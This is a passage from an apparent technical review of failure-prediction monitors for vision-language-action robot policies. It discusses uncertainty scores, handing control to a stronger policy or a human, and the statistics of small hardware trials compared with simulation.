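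Heads that read a single input can show which input is causing the problem. When the reported gripper position was wrong by 3 cm, the head that read only the robot's state detected every case, while the backbone head was at chance and the decoder head and VFD scored 0.62. An operator could use such signals to decide whether to check a camera or rephrase an instruction. But single-input heads miss unfamiliar combinations of familiar inputs. When the instruction came from another task and named objects absent from the scene, these heads all scored 0.5, while the decoder head scored 1.00 and VFD 0.97.

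The same unfamiliar input can also make one policy fail far more often and leave another unaffected. In the experiments by Li, Tan and colleagues, rewording the instruction lowered the original OpenVLA's success rate on one group of LIBERO tasks from 85.6% to 47.6%. It lowered the success rates of OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 only on LIBERO-Goal, where their success depended on the instruction, and OpenVLA-OFT lost just 10.4 points there. When the researchers trained the original OpenVLA further on reworded instructions, the loss disappeared. A monitor that flagged every unfamiliar wording would have been useful for the original policy before this training but would have raised needless alarms afterwards.

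Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, report a similar contrast between two changes to the camera image. Covering part of the image cut OpenVLA's success rate from 57% to 17%, whereas the policy never failed in 100 rollouts with shifted colours. But the colour result is hard to interpret, because the policy failed in 43 of 100 rollouts with unaltered images.

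### Would help have changed the outcome?

Even a correct prediction of failure is useful only if help improves the result. Keller and colleagues tested this by referring the most uncertain starts to a stronger policy, which stood in for a human helper. The benefit of referring a start is the stronger policy's success rate there minus the original policy's. Referral gains nothing if both policies always fail from that start, but it gains 50 percentage points if the original policy succeeds half the time and the stronger one always does.

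The researchers scored each ranking by its gain over random referral, measured at every possible share of referred starts. A score of 0 means the ranking was no better than random, and 1 means it was as good as a ranking made with hindsight.

| Ranking | Standard starts: all tasks together | Standard starts: within a task | Changed inputs: within a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder head | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.46 |
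| Backbone head | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| VFD | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| Number of demonstrations | 0.52 | – | – |
| One earlier attempt by each policy | – | 0.27 | 0.21 |

On the standard starts, the stronger policy had trained on demonstrations of all the tasks. Across tasks, the count was again as good as any score. Within a task, one earlier attempt by each policy was a better guide to which policy should act than any uncertainty score. When the inputs were changed, the uncertainty scores were the better guide, because they responded to visible problems while a single attempt was still noisy.

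The second experiment was favourable to referral because the stronger policy had trained on the same kinds of change. Both policies succeeded in 79% of rollouts from unchanged starts. The stronger policy succeeded in 50% with a blank wrist camera, 58% with strongly reworded instructions and 68% with synonyms. But it did 9 points worse than the original policy when part of the target was covered. Moving the camera hurt both policies about equally, so switching to the stronger policy would not have helped even if the robot had detected the movement.

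A familiarity score can also guide help during a rollout. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to predict random labels of +1 or −1 attached to every step of the successful demonstrations. If a situation occurs only once, the network can memorise its label. If it occurs n times with independent labels, the best prediction is their average, whose expected square is 1/n. An output of large magnitude therefore marks a rare situation. The network also receives the step number, because an open gripper is normal before a grasp but not after a lift. *VLAConf* then uses labelled successes and failures to convert the score into a probability of success.

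For π0.5 on the standard LIBERO tasks, this score predicted failure with an average AUROC of 0.876. A baseline that always predicted the average success rate had an AUROC of 0.5 but a lower calibration error (0.017 compared with 0.062). Elapsed time may explain part of the score's performance, since the network is given the step number and failed rollouts tend to run longer.

In 300 rollouts on LIBERO-Goal, briefly handing control to an expert policy in the 10% with the highest risk scores raised success from 88.7% to 94.7%, or 18 more successes for 30 handovers. Help in a random 9% of rollouts gave 89.7%, and a trigger at a fixed time gave 91.0% with the same amount of help. The advantage disappeared with more help. The fixed-time trigger reached 94.0% with help in 27.3% of rollouts, while the familiarity score reached 92.0% with help in 30%. The choice of which rollouts to help also relied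 on complete recordings, which a robot would not have while working.

A more direct test compares how a robot performs with and without help in nearly the same situation. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) reports this comparison for a simulated exploration robot, which covered 7.7 m² more ground after an intervention than when it continued alone.

### What the reanalysis leaves untested

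Keller and colleagues studied one small policy on ten simulated tasks, with three training runs. They chose their heads' settings through informal experiments and didn't compare the heads with simpler distance scores, such as the one in VLA-FAIL. The heads also depend on the policy's features, so if the policy represents a graspable mug and an ungraspable one in the same way, the score can't distinguish them. Neither their study nor the original one included Monte Carlo dropout, so the near parity with an ensemble doesn't show how the heads compare with dropout.

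Most of the scores were computed before the robot moved. In the referral tests, the stronger policy began from the same scene, so the results don't cover taking over when an object is already halfway to its target.

The tests during execution introduced a change at step 100 and compared the scores over the next 50 steps with those in an unchanged rollout. The AUROC was 0.80 for the backbone head, 0.79 for the decoder head and 0.76 for VFD. These results show that the scores react to a sudden change, but not that they rise before a failure or stay low in ordinary successful rollouts.

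A high AUROC would not guarantee useful warnings either. Mahato and Ren trained a probe on OpenVLA's internal features to recognise the steps just before a failure. Within failed rollouts it reached an AUROC of 0.972, though the training and test rollouts shared starting conditions. With the warning threshold at the 95th percentile of its scores on unaltered images, the probe still averaged 3.32 warnings per unaltered rollout.

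## What trials on physical robots can establish

A simulator can run thousands of rollouts and restart each one from exactly the same state, but a physical robot can't do either. According to *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), hardware evaluations of manipulation policies often consist of only 10 to 60 trials, and papers often don't report whether their comparisons are statistically valid. A failure monitor's miss rate is estimated from even fewer trials, because it depends only on the ones that fail.

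The table compares the main hardware tests. "Live" means the monitor computed its score while the robot moved, and "recorded" means it computed the score afterwards from saved data.

| Study | Robot and task | Calibration rollouts | Test rollouts | Failures | What changed | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson and colleagues, one arm | dVRK: shaping tissue | 30, successes and failures | 40 | 21 | Beef instead of chicken in half the trials | Live, with human takeover |
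| Thompson and colleagues, two arms | dVRK: shaping tissue | None new | 10 | 1 | New task | Live, with human takeover |
| Xu and colleagues | Two-armed Franka: folding a towel, cleaning a spill | 17–30 successes per setting | 20 or 50 per setting | 2–24 per setting | Towel pulled, crumpled or in a new colour | Apparently live |
| Römer and colleagues (2026) | Franka FR3: two bowl tasks, Lego brick in drawer | 10 successes per task | 152 | 67 | New background objects | At least partly recorded |
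| Lee and Har | TM5-900: cup in box | 20 successes | 50 | 20 | Black cup instead of green | Recorded |
| Lou and colleagues | Four robots, seven tasks | Successes, number not given | 70 | 70 | None specified | Recorded |

Recorded data make comparisons fairer because every monitor scores the same rollouts, but they don't show whether a monitor runs fast enough to use on a moving robot.

### What the counts support

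In the one-arm surgical trials, the position threshold missed 2 of 21 failures, or 9.5%. The miss rate over an unlimited number of similar trials could be quite different. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval, which contains the rates reasonably compatible with this count, runs from 1.2% to 30.4%. At a true rate of 30.4%, two or fewer misses in 21 failures would occur only 2.5% of the time, as would two or more at a true rate of 1.2%.

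The table applies the same method to other surgical results. Where the count is zero, it gives a one-sided 95% upper bound.

| Result | Count | Range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| One arm, position threshold: misses | 2 of 21 | 1% to 30% |
| One arm, position threshold: false alarms | 4 of 19 | 6% to 46% |
| Beef only, rotation threshold: misses | 0 of 10 | up to 26% |
| Two arms, position threshold: false alarms | 6 of 9 | 30% to 93% |
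| Two arms, rotation threshold: false alarms | 0 of 9 | up to 28% |
| Two arms, either threshold: misses | 0 of 1 | up to 95% |

The last row provides almost no evidence about the miss rate because it includes only one failure. A monitor that missed 19 of every 20 failures would still have a 5% chance of catching that one.

Small trials can still establish large effects. If the 23 alarms in the one-arm trials had come at random, the chance of catching at least 19 of the 21 failures would have been about 1 in 100,000. The score was therefore clearly related to the outcome, although the exact error rates remain uncertain. The ensemble policy succeeded in all 20 of its familiar trials and the dropout policy in none of its 10, which leaves no real doubt about which policy did the task better. These success counts don't show which method gives better warnings.

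Showing that a miss rate is low takes many more failures. If the true rate is 5%, the chance of no misses in n failures is 0.95ⁿ. This first drops below 5% at n = 59, so an experimenter needs 59 failures without a miss to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%. With one miss, the experimenter needs 93 failures, and with two, 124. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% takes 299 failures without a miss.

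A policy that fails in 10% of rollouts would produce 59 failures in about 590 rollouts. Even a good monitor, with a true miss rate of 2%, would catch all 59 only 30% of the time. An experimenter who expects an occasional miss should therefore plan for well over 100 failures.

### How many rollouts separate two monitors

When two monitors score the same rollouts, only the rollouts that exactly one monitor gets right help show which monitor is more accurate. The exact McNemar test calculates how likely these rollouts would be to split at least this unevenly between the monitors if each monitor were equally likely to be the right one.

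The counts for the surgical robot's two thresholds allow such a test, assuming that Thompson and colleagues applied both to the same 40 trials. The position threshold was right in 34 trials and the rotation threshold in 30. The results for the combined rule imply that the position threshold alone was right in six trials and the rotation threshold alone in two. If the two thresholds were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would occur 29% of the time, so the trials don't show that the position threshold is better.

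For planning a comparison, a useful approximation is

number of rollouts ≈ 7.85 × d / δ²

where d is the share of rollouts in which exactly one monitor is right, and δ is the difference in accuracy. The constant gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

| Difference in accuracy | Exactly one right in 20% of rollouts | Exactly one right in 40% of rollouts |
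|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 160 | 310 |
| 5 points | 630 | 1,260 |
| 3 points | 1,740 | 3,490 |

On the real arm, velocity-field disagreement (VFD) had a balanced accuracy of 0.73, compared with 0.70 for the novelty score logpZO. The detection and false alarm rates that Römer and colleagues report imply that the two monitors disagreed in at least a third of the 152 rollouts. The standard error of the difference is then at least 4 points, larger than the 3-point difference. Confirming a true lead of 3 points would take nearly 2,000 rollouts.

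A decisive test of ensembles against dropout would need fewer rollouts if the gap between their detection rates were large. Suppose an ensemble detects 90% of failures and dropout detects 80%, at the same false alarm rate, and for 20% of failures exactly one of the two raises an alarm. By the same formula, the experimenter needs about 160 failures. If 40% of rollouts fail, that takes about 400 rollouts, ten times as many as in the one-arm surgical trials.

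### Outcomes hidden by a takeover

Once a person takes over, nobody can observe whether the robot would have failed, but counting hits and false alarms in the surgical trials requires knowing this. Thompson and colleagues do not describe how they determined the outcome for all 23 trials with an alarm. Their figure captions describe examples in which they let the robot finish alone after it requested help, so they may have done this in every trial.

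A second run of the same trial could end differently because of a slight change in the tissue's position. If two of the 19 trials counted as correctly predicted failures had succeeded instead, the miss rate would rise only from 9.5% to 10.5%, but the false alarm rate would rise from 21% to 29%.

The other studies in the table avoided the problem by not letting the monitor interrupt the robot. Xu and colleagues, Römer and colleagues, and Lee and Har compared the alarms with each rollout's outcome. Lou and colleagues collected failed rollouts and marked when each failure began. None of these tests shows which failing rollouts a person could have rescued.

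A robot in regular use can't ignore all its alarms, but it could ignore a random share of them where a failure would do no harm. Suppose a monitor raises 200 alarms, the robot ignores 40 chosen at random, and 30 of those 40 rollouts fail. Then about 75% of all the alarms, or 150, were probably correct. If ten rollouts without an alarm also failed, the estimated miss rate is 10 in 160, or about 6%. Without the ignored alarms, the operator would know about the ten misses but not how many alarms were correct.

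### Choices that change the score

Experimenters decide how hard the test is, which affects how often the policy fails. Policies failed in 53% of the one-arm surgical trials, 44% of the rollouts in the tests by Römer and colleagues and 40% of those with the black cup. Such high rates give researchers enough failures to study but make alarms look more reliable than they would be in ordinary use. In the surgical trials, 19 of 23 alarms (83%) were correct. If the policy failed 5% of the time and the miss and false alarm rates stayed the same, about 18% of alarms would be correct.

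Xu and colleagues had few failures to test on, because their towel-folding policy failed in only 2 of 50 rollouts under normal conditions. They put both failures into a test set of 20 rollouts, so catching or missing one of them changes balanced accuracy by 25 percentage points. When a person disturbed the towel, the policy failed in 5 of 50 rollouts. All five went into another test set of 20, so the failure rate was 25% in the test set but 10% across all 50 rollouts. This inflates the share of alarms that are correct, but it doesn't bias the miss rate.

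A trial's results also depend on how its failures arise. In the surgical comparison by Huang and colleagues, the best detector caught nearly all provoked failures but only about 88% of natural ones. A test made up mainly of provoked failures, such as covered cameras and dropped objects, could therefore overstate how well a monitor detects everyday mistakes.

Whether a trial succeeds also depends partly on how researchers define success. Xu and colleagues counted towel folding as a success only if the robot had also pushed the folded towel to the corner of the table, and spill cleaning only if the towel was back where it started. Lee and Har counted a rollout as a failure if the robot had not finished after predicting 35 action chunks, or if someone stopped it for safety. Some of the stopped attempts might have succeeded without that intervention.

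The time limit for each trial can change a monitor's score even when its alarms stay the same. The balanced accuracy of 0.825 that Lee and Har report could come, for example, from flagging 17 of 20 failures and raising no alarm in 24 of 30 successes. If three of the flagged failures were slow attempts that would have succeeded with more time, a longer limit would turn those three hits into false alarms and lower the balanced accuracy to 0.775.

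Tuning on a few failures adds uncertainty. Lee and Har chose the strength of their weight noise using 10 failures and 20 successes. The AUROC was 0.72, 0.75 and 0.74 at the three lowest settings, but with so few rollouts the standard error of each value is about 0.10, which is too large to tell which of the three is best.

Choosing the best result after testing also creates bias. *SuperSuit* (2026) tests three saved versions of each policy in 20 rollouts and reports the best one, while warning that this inflates success rates. If all three versions had a true success rate of 50%, the best of them would score nearly 60% on average. The same bias arises when a researcher tries several monitors and reports only the best one.

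### One robot, one room, one policy

The intervals above assume that each trial is an independent draw from the conditions of interest. *Physical AI* points out that shared setups, operators and continuous operation can make robot trials correlated. For example, a camera that has shifted slightly affects every rollout that day.

*Mulligan* (2026) relays a case in which a policy succeeded in 13 of 20 trials and then, after an unrelated change to the lab, in none of 8 trials from identical starts. A drop that large would occur by chance about once in 500 times. A change to the lab like this could also make an alarm threshold out of date.

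A shared policy causes a similar problem, because a lead of a few points on one trained policy may not carry over to the next, even with unlimited test rollouts. Römer and colleagues trained ten ensembles on the simulated T-block task, and the balanced accuracy of VFD had a standard deviation of 5 points across them. If each ensemble had its own 200 test rollouts, chance differences in those rollouts would explain only about 3 points, and the rest would come from training.

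Published error margins often cover only some sources of variation. The standard deviation of 0.01 for VFD's balanced accuracy on the real arm comes from three sets of calibration rollouts, so it does not cover the choice of test rollouts, the robot or the trained policies. *SuperSuit* states that its intervals cover chance in the 20 rollouts, but not differences between training runs or the selection of the best version.

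Repeating the training is hardly possible for the largest policies. In the tests by Lou and colleagues, pretraining lengthened the average warning in all seven tasks, which would happen by chance 1 time in 128 if pretraining made no difference. But the pretraining took about 20 days on 64 processors, and they call a second comparable run impractical. The result is therefore stronger evidence that this particular pretrained model helps than that pretraining helps in general.

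### Current practice in robot evaluation

*CLIFT* (2026) notes that small differences in object placement, lighting or wear can outweigh the differences between methods, so it tests every policy from the same five to ten starting layouts per task.

*The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026) adds blinding and interleaving. The robot runs all the policies in random order from one fixed start before the operator moves on to the next, and the operator doesn't know which policy is running. Changes in lighting, wear and attention then affect all policies about equally.

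*Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* (2026) shows how this works in detail:

1. A block consists of one instruction and one layout, which the operator restores from reference photographs.
2. Each policy attempts the block three times, under an anonymous label and in a rotating order.
3. The researchers average the results within each block and then compare policies block by block.

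The final comparison had 28 blocks and 420 trials of five policies. The researchers dropped five further blocks before scoring because they couldn't reproduce the layouts reliably. They resampled whole blocks rather than single trials to calculate the intervals, since repeats of one layout add less information than new layouts. If outcomes within a block had a correlation of 0.3, the 84 trials per policy would provide only as much information as 84 / (1 + 2 × 0.3), or about 53, independent trials.

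Monitors are easier to compare than policies because several can score the same rollout, so experimenters don't need to alternate between them. They should still alternate between familiar and changed conditions. If they collect all the calibration rollouts on Monday and all the rollouts with a new object on Friday, a high score on Friday could come from the object or from something else that changed during the week. The person who judges success should not see the monitors' alarms.

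Sequential tests can reduce the number of trials by letting experimenters check the results as they come in and stop once the evidence is strong enough. An ordinary test is unsuitable for this because checking the results at five evenly spaced points, and stopping at the first significant one, raises the chance of a false finding from 5% to about 14%. A sequential test keeps the overall chance at 5% by using stricter limits at each check. *Physical AI* describes a sequential test for comparing robot policies that needs up to 32% fewer trials than alternatives of equal power.

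Grading partial progress can save even more trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) reports that a sequential test on graded scores cuts hardware trials by about 45%. In one case, the test needed 18 trials to establish a difference that would have taken 80 if only success or failure had been recorded. Researchers comparing monitors could similarly grade each caught failure by its lead time. They would still need 59 failures to bound the miss rate, because a miss has no lead time to grade.

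Many studies still fall short of these standards. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, which *Physical AI* cites, criticises poor reporting of trial counts, starting conditions, success criteria and uncertainty. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* finds that even RoboArena, a project with hundreds of double-blind comparisons at seven institutions, reports neither confidence intervals nor the number of trials per policy.

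Ordinary comparisons of robot policies often use far too few trials. *Physical AI* gives the example of success rates of 60% and 70% over 20 trials, which may differ only by chance. Detecting a true difference of that size would take about 350 trials per policy if each policy were tested in separate trials.

### What simulation can add

Simulation can supply the failures that hardware tests lack. Researchers can also reset a simulation to the moment of an alarm and run it both with and without help. This shows whether the robot would have failed on its own, which a physical trial can't show once someone has helped.

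Monitors may rank differently on a physical robot than in simulation. The table shows the balanced accuracy that Römer and colleagues measured with SmolVLA policies, in simulation with an altered background and on the real arm with added background objects.

| Score | Simulation, altered background | Real arm, new background objects |
|---|---|---|
| VFD | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Action-chunk entropy (ACE) | 0.74 | 0.54 |
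| STAC | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| logpZO | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Random network distillation (RND) | 0.66 | 0.69 |

VFD came first both in simulation and on hardware, but ACE and STAC fell from second and third to the bottom. The tasks and the exact changes also differed, so the simulator may not have caused this drop. Lee and Har saw a similar change in ranking, with RND weak in simulation and best on the robot. In tests by Xu and colleagues, the thresholds were also less reliable on hardware.

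Contact and soft materials are especially hard to simulate because a simulator has to approximate friction, the exact points where surfaces touch, and how a material stretches and folds. A small error in any of these can decide whether a grasp holds or slips. Thompson and colleagues say the gap between simulation and reality is particularly hard to close for the soft objects common in surgery. Their ensemble trained only on a simulated soft box, but it succeeded in all 20 familiar trials on real chicken. This shows that simulation can be realistic enough to train a policy for ordinary cases, but not that it reproduces how real tissue slips or folds when the policy fails.

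A small number of trials on a physical robot can correct a failure rate estimated from many simulated rollouts. Suppose a policy fails in 20% of 5,000 simulated rollouts. From 50 matched starts, it fails 14 times on the robot (28%) and 9 times in simulation (18%). The simulated failure rate is 10 points too low on the matched starts, so adding 10 points to the original 20% gives a corrected estimate of 30%.

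The simulated trials help more when the same starts fail in simulation and on hardware. With the best weighting of the correction, the variance of the estimate is 1 − ρ² times that of the hardware trials alone, where ρ is the correlation between simulated and real outcomes. If ρ is 0.8, the 50 hardware trials with the correction give the same precision as about 139 without it. If ρ is 0.3, which is more plausible when the result depends on contact, they give the same precision as only about 55.

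*Beyond Binary Success* notes that rigorous methods exist for combining data from simulation and physical robots, but that they do not address comparisons between policies. Estimating a monitor's miss rate this way would be even harder, because starting conditions that lead to failure on the robot may lead to success in simulation, leaving no simulated failure for the monitor to detect or miss.
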